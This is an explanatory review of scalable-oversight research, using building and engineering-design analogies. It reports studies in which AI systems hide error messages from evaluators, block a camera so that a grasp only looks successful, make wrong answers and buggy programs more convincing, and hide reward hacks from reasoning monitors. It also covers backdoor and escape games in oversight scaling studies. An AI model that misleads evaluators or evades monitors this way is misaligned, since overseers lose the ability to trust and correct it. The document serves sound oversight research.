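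*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models training on the choices of an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI system does. The evaluator compares pairs of attempts at a task, forms a belief about what is hidden, and tends to choose the attempt with the higher expected value under that belief. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, standard training favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value, which is the value the evaluator would expect from what is visible. In a simple case, the attempt is a generated design and the evaluator sees only a picture of it.

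Their main theorem compares a model that is best by apparent value with a model that is truly best, assuming that neither is best on both measures and that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. For any model,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The approval-trained model has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best model, so apparent value minus true value is larger for it. It must therefore cause more overestimation than the best model does, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. "Deceptive" refers to the false beliefs that the training rewards, and the theorem does not assume that the model intends to deceive.

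In a house, leaving out the post and hiding the overlong joists would be deceptive inflation. Overjustification would be adding visible braces to a sound frame because a doubtful evaluator would otherwise reject it. The braces waste timber but don't make the house unsafe.

Lang and colleagues give two examples from software. In one, an AI assistant installs two packages and can hide any error messages from the log that the evaluator reads. If the evaluator assumes that a log without errors means no harm was done, training teaches the assistant to hide its failures. In the other, a successful installation prints nothing by default. If the evaluator is too suspicious of missing output, training teaches the assistant to print long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Neither more trust nor more suspicion solves the problem in general, since each can cause one of these failures.

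Knowing exactly what evaluators see and believe would help developers infer what evaluators value, but it would not always be enough. Suppose two frames look identical and the evaluator thinks each is equally likely. Ratings then reveal only the average of the two frames' values. If the average is 5, the frames could be worth 5 and 5, 0 and 10, or 10 and 0, and no number of ratings would show which. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result that identifies exactly what the ratings leave undetermined. In some settings, the ratings leave nothing important undetermined, and small errors in the developers' account of the evaluator's beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred values. In others, the values consistent with the ratings include some that would make a harmful behaviour look optimal.

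Lang and colleagues also ran four small tests with a simulated evaluator. Standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three tests. In one of those three, according to the theory, the ratings did not contain enough information, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck.

The theory has an exception when evaluators know precisely how the model behaves and reason perfectly. Apparent and true value would then be equal on average, even if the evaluators saw nothing. In the example with ten rounds, such evaluators would know by round four that most designs were flawed and would approve them less readily. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it shows that part of the harm comes from evaluators not updating their beliefs as training changes the model. For instance, evaluators who learned from human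 engineers' designs may keep assuming that a tidy exterior has an ordinary frame behind it.

### The robot hand in front of the camera

In the best-known demonstration, an early paper titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had non-experts choose between pairs of short clips of an AI agent's behaviour, and used those choices to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People gave feedback on about 0.1 percent of an agent's interactions, so nearly all training relied on the predictions of a reward model trained on their choices.

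OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the object and the camera. In the flat picture that evaluators saw, it appeared to be grasping the object. Casper and colleagues explain that the evaluators could not tell the difference.

This example closely matches the theory. Evaluators could not see depth, and a side view would have revealed the gap between hand and object. The robot could also have learned a good solution, unlike a model that lacks the information to do the task, but training still produced one that only looked right. Blocking the camera was presumably easier to learn than closing the fingers around something. This is an anecdote rather than a controlled comparison, so it shows that the failure can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

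### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect with real evaluators. They trained small language models either to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, or to write a program. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct, and they paid evaluators more for accurate judgments.

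The training scores for the question task came from two reward models, one fitted to people's general preferences between chatbot replies and one fitted to judgments of similar arguments. The table shows how well the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training.

| Task and training score | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
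| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less when they were wrong. This suggests that the training score caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

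The programming task is the closer parallel to engineering design, because a full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, serves as ground truth. Wen and colleagues used no human ratings in training. They had noticed in a pilot that evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

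After training, wrong programs often passed every test that evaluators thought of, whereas before training they had typically failed the first one. Their logic also became more tangled, and they used fewer helper functions. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs had become good at passing.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the question task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, and an AI model estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. In their rerun of the original set-up, the model answered with the same letter about 98 percent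 of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody has shown how the false acceptances in the table would change under the corrected set-up. Wen's team told them that it had deliberately limited the reward models' view, following earlier work in which human judges also could not read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary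 practice.

That objection is convincing, but the corrected experiment also fits the theory. A reward model without the passage is an extreme case of an evaluator who can't see what matters. Training did not improve accuracy when the passage was missing, but improved it a great deal once the passage was restored. This comparison does not isolate the evaluator's effect, because the model being trained had also lacked the passage and could not have learned to answer correctly whatever the reward. A design generator, by contrast, can usually produce a sound design. The 24-point increases in approved wrong answers are therefore a poor guide to what would happen when reviewers see most of a design and the generator has the full brief.

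The programming result has fewer flaws, but about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. Part of the loss of readability could come from that limit rather than from any advantage in confusing people.

### A penalty that reduced the admissions

Reviewers may also have an AI system's notes, which can mention a compromise that the picture doesn't show, but training can remove this evidence too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, language about hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

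Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model. The report also says that features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. If those features track the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks grew from about 11 to 46. On that assumption, anyone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have seen the count fall by more than half while hacking increased by about a quarter.

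In a similar run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in talk, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26 percent rise, because hacking can increase during training without any such penalty. Google cites the incident as an example of why it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

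A design agent could face the same pressure. Suppose reviewers reject any report in which the agent discloses that a joist exceeds its permitted span. The agent can regain their approval by shortening the joist or by leaving out the disclosure, and leaving it out requires no redesign.

### How far this applies to physical designs

None of these demonstrations trained a model to design a physical object. The robot hand comes closest, since the evaluators misjudged distance in a physical scene, but the movement they judged was simulated. Like engineering designs, Wen and colleagues' programs have requirements that a reviewer can check only by testing. The persuasive answers and Google's unmentioned hacks are relevant to physical design only by analogy.

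Training and search have produced similar failures in physical design when a formula or simulator scored the designs, as with the slabs under figurines and the chip layouts tuned for macro wirelength. These cases don't establish that human evaluators would overlook the same kinds of problems when giving approval.

The rating experiments give some idea of which way approval would push. With only pictures of two drones, 89 percent of participants chose the one with the worse simulated performance. Reward models usually follow the rule

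odds of preferring A to B = e^(score of A − score of B)

so the worse drone would score about 2.1 higher. A generator that started by producing the two drones equally often would, with β at 1, end up producing the worse one 89 percent of the time. With β at 0.5, the share would exceed 98 percent. When participants had the performance figures beside the picture, 64 percent chose the better drone, and training on those choices would have favoured it instead. This is only one pair of drones, however.

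In the shear-wall study, training on the designers' scores would have made layouts that exceed a limit rarer, because the only two that did so received the lowest scores. This differs from the drone case and is a reason not to assume that hidden flaws always spread.

In a direct experiment, researchers would train one copy of a generator on people's ratings of pictures and another on simulation results, and simulate the outputs of both after every round. Both kinds of training already exist for 3D objects. Before starting, researchers should measure how often people approve flawed designs and how often they approve sound ones, because the ratio of the two rates predicts whether a flaw will spread.

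That measurement needs a sample large enough to detect even a small bias, because a small bias adds up over repeated selection. If people approved 65 percent of flawed designs and 60 percent of sound ones, ten rounds of selection would raise the share of flawed designs from 20 to 36 percent. With one verdict per design, the researchers would need about 750 designs of each kind for a five-point difference to be twice its standard error.

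## Helping evaluators judge what they cannot see

Some oversight methods give an evaluator evidence that a picture of the design lacks, such as a joist's length and a table of permitted spans. Others add a second opinion about the same picture, which can catch something the first evaluator overlooked. But additional evaluators can't determine the joist's length if nothing in the picture shows it.

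### AI judges of pictures

A vision-language model is the cheapest source of a second opinion. *TO-Agents* used one to steer topology optimisation towards branching, tree-like shapes for a phone stand and a cantilever beam. An AI agent revised the software's settings four times per run, and a separate AI judge scored each design from 1 to 5. Four people later scored the same 100 designs using the same instructions.

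The AI judge's mean score for the beams was 3.00, close to the human reviewers' 2.97, but it gave individual beams the same score as a human reviewer only 20 percent of the time. The kappa was −0.06, which means they agreed about as often as they would by chance. Pairs of human reviewers gave matching scores for 40 to 46 percent of the beams. The AI did somewhat better on the phone stands, with 32 percent exact agreement and a kappa of 0.14.

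The averages matched partly because the judge rarely used either end of the scale. A judge who answers 3 every time will be close to most people's average and within one point of any rating of 2, 3 or 4, but those scores don't distinguish good designs from bad ones.

The AI judge and the people all scored branching, not strength, so even perfect agreement between them would not have shown that the stand could hold a phone. In one run, the agent cut the share of the design space filled with material from 15 percent to 3 percent over three revisions, and the judge's score rose. A structure with a fifth of the material is normally much less stiff, but the score did not measure stiffness.

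Li, Lin and Ye (2026), in *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content*, gave AI judges the more precise task of deciding whether a 3D object meets a stated requirement, such as having four side openings. On 400 examples, people scored 87.8 percent on average and GPT-6 Astra scored 66.2 percent, while guessing would score 50 percent. Across the full set of 2,581 examples, GPT-6 Astra accepted 39 percent of those that broke the requirement and rejected 11 percent of those that met it. It was especially lenient about faces, accepting 89 of 100 edited faces that no longer showed the same person.

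People supplied or confirmed the right answers for most of the ten tasks, so a high score mainly means agreement with careful human reviewers. The clearest exception is a task about whether a robot's gripper would hold an object, where the answers come from a physics simulation. People judged 80 percent of 40 grasps correctly, and GPT-6 Astra judged 57.5 percent correctly. This small sample suggests that people can judge some physical facts from pictures, though imperfectly.

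Li and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge can pick the best of several designs. They generated 16 objects from each of 40 pictures and listed seven requirements for each picture. GPT-6 Astra picked an object that met all seven for 22 of the 40 pictures (55 percent), compared with 26.7 percent for random picks. The highest possible score was 90 percent, because only 36 of the sets contained a fully correct object. The researchers calculated this ceiling, which they call a "human oracle", by using the final human labels to find the best object in each set.

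This gain is useful to anyone who wants objects that match their pictures. The researchers chose pictures with enough visible detail to support the requirements, so they did not test hidden constraints, and a chair that meets all seven requirements could still collapse.

An AI judge can also correctly reject a design but give the wrong reason. Across all ten models, 36.5 percent of correct rejections came with an explanation that did not match the real fault, though the figure for GPT-6 Astra was only about 13 percent. A designer who trusts a wrong explanation may repair the wrong part.

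### Writing the requirements down

Evaluators can also list the requirements a design must meet before anyone judges it. In *EngiAgent*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this for 53 engineering problems, including power scheduling, infrastructure planning and drone control. Two experts judged each problem's feasibility and wrote down its essential requirements, and a more senior expert settled disagreements. A program could then test an AI system's numerical solution against the list, and experts confirmed the result.

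The two experts initially disagreed on 4 of the 53 problems. One dispute was about an electricity market with a battery that starts the day half full. The experts agreed on six requirements, such as balancing supply and demand every hour and never charging and discharging at once. One of them also wanted the battery to end the day with enough charge, and considered the problem infeasible without that rule. The final ruling was that the rule is a matter of policy, because it is not in the brief.

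A written list of rules makes such disagreements easier to resolve. Two people arguing over whether a schedule "looks workable" may never discover that they disagree about the battery. Once the battery rule is written down, the operator can say whether tomorrow's supply depends on it, and a program can check every schedule against it.

Written requirements also help evaluators spot solutions that read well but aren't feasible. MM-Agent, an earlier system for mathematical modelling, averaged 8.1 out of 10 for modelling and reasoning quality using the language model DeepSeek-V3, but only 3 of its 53 solutions were feasible. EngiAgent averaged 7.2 with the same model, and 40 of its solutions were feasible.

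Initial agreement on 49 of 53 problems sounds like strong evidence that the experts were right, but agreement is not accuracy. Suppose each expert gives the right verdict with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 92 percent is equally consistent with experts being right 96 percent of the time (p = 0.96) or only 4 percent of the time (p = 0.04). We reject the second value only because of what we already know about experts.

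The assumption that evaluators make independent errors is the weaker one. Two engineers with the same training may forget the same requirement and agree on the wrong answer. If they both approved every design in a batch where one in five was unsound, they would agree every time and be right 80 percent of the time. In the bracket experiment, whole groups of raters did share the same wrong ranking. A list of requirements lets a program check a hidden constraint, but only if somebody thought to include it.

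### Counting what an inspector misses

Engineers who inspect welds and aircraft parts have long faced a similar problem, because a crack can be hard or impossible to see in an X-ray image. They measure how often inspectors find flaws of known sizes and plot the results as a probability-of-detection curve.

In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) used simulated X-ray images of a weld containing 105 cracks, because making that many realistic cracks in metal would be very expensive. Each image had zero to three cracks. Five inspectors examined all the images twice, about a week apart, and the researchers recorded which cracks the inspectors found.

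Their model gives every inspection a threshold, the depth at which the inspector would just notice the crack. The average threshold was 33.4 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and it varied for four reasons:

| Source of variation in the threshold | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Differences between cracks of the same depth | 14.9 microns |
| Differences between inspectors | 4.1 microns |
| The same inspector looking again | 2.1 microns |
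| Particular inspectors struggling with particular cracks | 0.8 microns |

The total spread is the square root of the sum of the squares, or about 15.6 microns. The probability of detection is then

Φ((depth − 33.4) / 15.6)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With these estimates, an inspector would find about 20 percent of cracks 20 microns deep, 66 percent at 40 microns and 90 percent at 53 microns.

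Squaring the figures in the table shows that differences between cracks account for about 91 percent of the variation. Some cracks were narrow or lay under a thick part of the weld, so they left little trace in the image. A second look by the same inspector would help little with those, and even a better inspector would gain only a few microns. A view from another angle might help far more, because turning a tight crack by a few degrees can make it appear in an X-ray or vanish from it. Xia and colleagues distinguish a crack that leaves no signal from an inspector's lapse of attention, and a hidden constraint differs from an oversight in the same way.

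Inspectors also missed far more cracks when they could adjust the display's grey scale themselves, so the researchers had to repeat the inspections with fixed settings.

The same approach would work for people who approve AI-generated designs. Researchers would plant one known flaw in each of several sound designs, confirm each flaw by calculation, and mix the flawed designs with sound ones. An evaluator might then see exterior pictures of, say, 160 houses, some of which have a planted flaw.

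| House | Shown | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| Porch post missing | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Floor joists too long | 40 | 34 | 85% |

The evaluator approved 38 of the 80 flawed houses, a false-acceptance rate of 48 percent. That rate depends on the mix of flaws. If a generator produced nine houses with overlong joists for every house with a missing post, the rate would be 78 percent.

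The separate rates are more informative because they show that the evaluator is good at spotting a missing post but approves houses with joists that are too long exactly as often as sound houses. An approval therefore gives no information about joist length.

Repeating the test with an aid shows whether the aid helps evaluators see the constraint. Suppose the aid is a cutaway drawing with dimensions. If approvals of houses with overlong joists fall to 15 percent and approvals of sound houses stay at 85 percent, the drawing has helped evaluators see the fault. If both fall to 50 percent, it has only made them more suspicious. The test must include sound designs to distinguish these outcomes. A detection curve alone doesn't count false alarms, so an inspector who marked every spot on every weld would get a perfect score.

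Researchers could also vary how far the joists exceed the limit and plot how often evaluators catch the flaw, as weld inspectors do for crack depth. They would need many examples of each flaw, because an evaluator who approves none of 40 flawed designs could still wrongly approve about 7 percent of such designs over the long run.

A more basic limitation of planted flaws is that researchers can plant only the kinds they know about. An AI generator may make different mistakes, and training it on evaluators' approval can favour the mistakes they miss. Researchers therefore need to measure the rates again whenever the generator changes.

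### Debate and critique

The methods so far assume that someone knows the right answer or can write down the requirements. Scalable oversight also has to work when the evaluator can do neither. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight methods by "sandwiching", or choosing a task where an AI system knows more than the people supervising it but less than experts. The supervisors work with the AI or another aid, without expert help, and researchers then use experts' answers to judge how well they did.

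In an early version from 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. The model was much weaker than today's, and it was not trying to mislead anyone.

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge decides between them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

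Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and a single adviser with 507 people across five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the debates, judges chose between two statements, read three short rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change.

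The debate group's 16-point improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028) but less impressive than it sounds, because the group started below 50 percent. Judges who ignored the debate and guessed at random would have gained almost nine of those points. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the final accuracy of 57.6 percent has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The debate group's final lead over the single-adviser group could also be due to chance. Debate probably helped, but the judges were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

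Weaker AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0, though the drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

Judges in these debates could weigh the arguments but had no documents or measurements to check them against. In earlier experiments, debaters had a text that the judge could not read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate could beat consultancy there because debaters brought the judge evidence from the text, and that the advantage weakened when the judge could read it too. For a house, the equivalent would be a debater who can open the design file and quote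 the length of joist 14, which would reveal a hidden constraint. Arguing about a picture of the exterior would only add opinions.

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One AI system proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. In three of the five combinations of stronger and weaker models they tried, adding the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for right answers stayed about the same.

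The critic made no difference in the other two combinations. There, it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise its objection without checking it. In the three where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked its claims. These differences plausibly explain the results, but five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and no humans took part. Developers could still test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

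Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of rebuttal neither helped nor hurt, so stopping after one critique saves effort.

### Overseers that fall further behind

A method that works when the judge is slightly weaker may fail when the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having AI overseers play against AI opponents of different abilities. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, where

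overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(rating gap / 400))

An overseer rated 400 points below the opponent in a particular game should win about one time in eleven. General ability translates into skill more in some games than in others, so Engels and colleagues rated the models separately for each role in each game. They then estimated the chance of successful oversight across a gap of 400 points in general ability, allowing for intermediate overseers that each supervise a slightly stronger system.

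| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding the secret traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI to escape control | 9.4% |

The rates fall further against stronger systems. Debate's lead comes partly from its rules, because a judge who picks one of two sides at random is right half the time.

The backdoor game is the one most like reviewing a design with a hidden flaw. The opponent alters a program so that it still passes its ordinary tests but gives a wrong result for one chosen input. More capable opponents won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker opponents. The programs were short, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, so the 10 percent figure is not an estimate for human engineers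 who review designs.

### When a calculation can settle the disagreement

If two AI systems disagree about whether a floor joist sags too far, somebody can run the calculation, so the judge doesn't have to decide which system sounds more convincing. The critic's job then changes from persuading the judge to saying which test would expose the fault. The critic might claim that "joist 14 is 4.5 metres long and its limit is 3.8", which an evaluator can check in a minute, rather than offer an opinion such as "the floor looks weak".

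Directing evaluators to the points where two AI systems disagree helps most with large designs. A house frame may have several hundred members, but the systems may disagree about only one of them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies this idea in a general setting, directing a weaker judge to the point that decides a disagreement so that the judge need not evaluate the whole output. It reports that accuracy improved by 12.9 percent on average, and by up to 27.5 percent in some conditions.

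A critic can also ask for a test that nobody ran. Even a critic who knew nothing about gears could have told the agent that designed the alarm clock to test the whole alarm sequence.

The person running a check can still get it wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If both rates are at most 10 percent, a false claim survives one round at most 20 percent of the time and three independent rounds at most 0.8 percent of the time.

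The rounds of checking must again be independent. A check of the outside of a house passes every frame with an overlong joist, so repeating it a thousand times would never catch the flaw. More rounds help when each has some chance of detecting the flaw, which requires at least one to use evidence about the hidden constraint.

Two systems could both do the arithmetic correctly for the 4-metre joist and still reach opposite verdicts, because one used the house benchmark's load and the other used the lower load that the real joist spacing implies. The simulator cannot show which load is right, but the disagreement is now about one number. A person can look up or measure that number, which is much easier than judging whether the house is safe.

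Evaluators still need to know what the simulation omits. The order in which they see the evidence may also matter, since pictures led many people away from the drone with the better numbers.

### Checking in stages

AI systems often produce designs much faster than anyone can evaluate them, as Tschand and colleagues observe of computing systems. Designers can run quick checks first and save the slower ones for the designs that pass.

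Suppose a generator produces 10,000 brackets, and fully simulating each one takes ten minutes. Simulating them all on one computer would take 69 days. A program can first remove brackets that are disconnected, too large or made from a material that isn't available. If 1,000 remain, simulating them would take about a week.

The order of the checks should depend on how reliably they identify unsound designs, as well as how much time and money they take. An early check should reject only designs that are almost certainly unsound, because rejected designs don't reach the later checks. A bracket with a missing connection can be rejected early, but a chip layout shouldn't be rejected early for a high wirelength estimate, which can be a weak predictor of final speed. An unusual appearance might justify a closer look but not a rejection.

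Physical tests come last, and people naturally want to run them on the designs that scored best. *TO-Agents*, for example, 3D-printed some of the phone stands that its AI judge had scored highest. This makes sense when the aim is to make a phone stand, but it cannot show how many good stands the judge rejected.

Consider 1,000 designs that have gone through all the computer checks. The true totals below are unknown to the people running the process.

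| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Rejected | 120 | 680 | 800 |

If engineers build and test 20 randomly chosen accepted designs, they will find about two failures and can correctly conclude that roughly 10 percent of the accepted designs are unsound. But they would expect the same result whether the checks had rejected no sound designs or 700.

Suppose they also test 40 randomly chosen rejected designs and find that six are sound. That is 15 percent, which suggests that about 120 of the 800 rejected designs were sound and that the process rejected about 40 percent of all the sound designs. The estimate of 120 is rough, with a 95 percent interval from about 57 to 230, but they could not have made it without testing some of the rejected designs.

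Engineers also need the sample of rejected designs to measure how well the process catches bad ones. The process let through 20 of 700 unsound designs, or about 3 percent. If engineers tested only accepted designs, they could estimate the 20 but could not tell whether the checks had caught 680 unsound designs or none.

The choice of rejected designs has to be random. Engineers who pick the ones that look promising will find too many sound designs, and those who pick the obvious failures will find too few. If some kinds of design are rare, engineers can sample them more heavily and correct for it afterwards by giving each result a weight of

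1 / probability that the design was chosen for testing

A design with a one in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 designs. Dangerous designs need a safer test, such as a scale model or a gradually increasing load behind a barrier.

False rejections matter if the results feed back into the design process, even though a design that is never built hurts nobody. Suppose evaluators reject asymmetrical drones because they look wrong, and the team builds only symmetrical ones. The symmetrical drones fly well, which seems to confirm the evaluators' judgment, although nobody has tested whether the asymmetrical drones could fly. A generator trained on these successes then stops proposing asymmetrical ones.

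### Work that no simulator can check

Policy proposals, research plans and legal strategies have no equivalent of finite element analysis, but a reviewer can sometimes check parts of them. The reviewer can recalculate a budget, read the cited law or compare a forecast with what happened a year later. Splitting the work into claims that can be checked is the nearest equivalent to listing a building's requirements, though a plan can still be bad when every claim in it is correct.

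Researchers could also plant errors here, by inserting a wrong figure into one policy report, leaving an important cost out of another, and counting how many reviewers approve each. The results would show which of these mistakes reviewers miss and whether an AI critic helps them. This method would not measure how often reviewers miss mistakes that the researchers could not think of, which may be the most important ones in work without a simulator.

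The design evidence gives good reason to distrust some substitutes for checking. Agreement between reviewers, a high average score and a record of testing only accepted work can all look reassuring even when many verdicts are wrong. These weaknesses aren't specific to brackets or houses, so they should also apply to policy reports.

A false-acceptance rate for floor joists depends on what pictures of houses show, so nobody should use it to predict how often an economist will miss a flaw in a tax proposal. A method that works with a simulator also may not work without one. Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis that their results transfer to such work. The critics in their study helped by giving the judge something to check, such as an input that made the program fail, but a critic of a tax proposal can seldom offer such decisive evidence.
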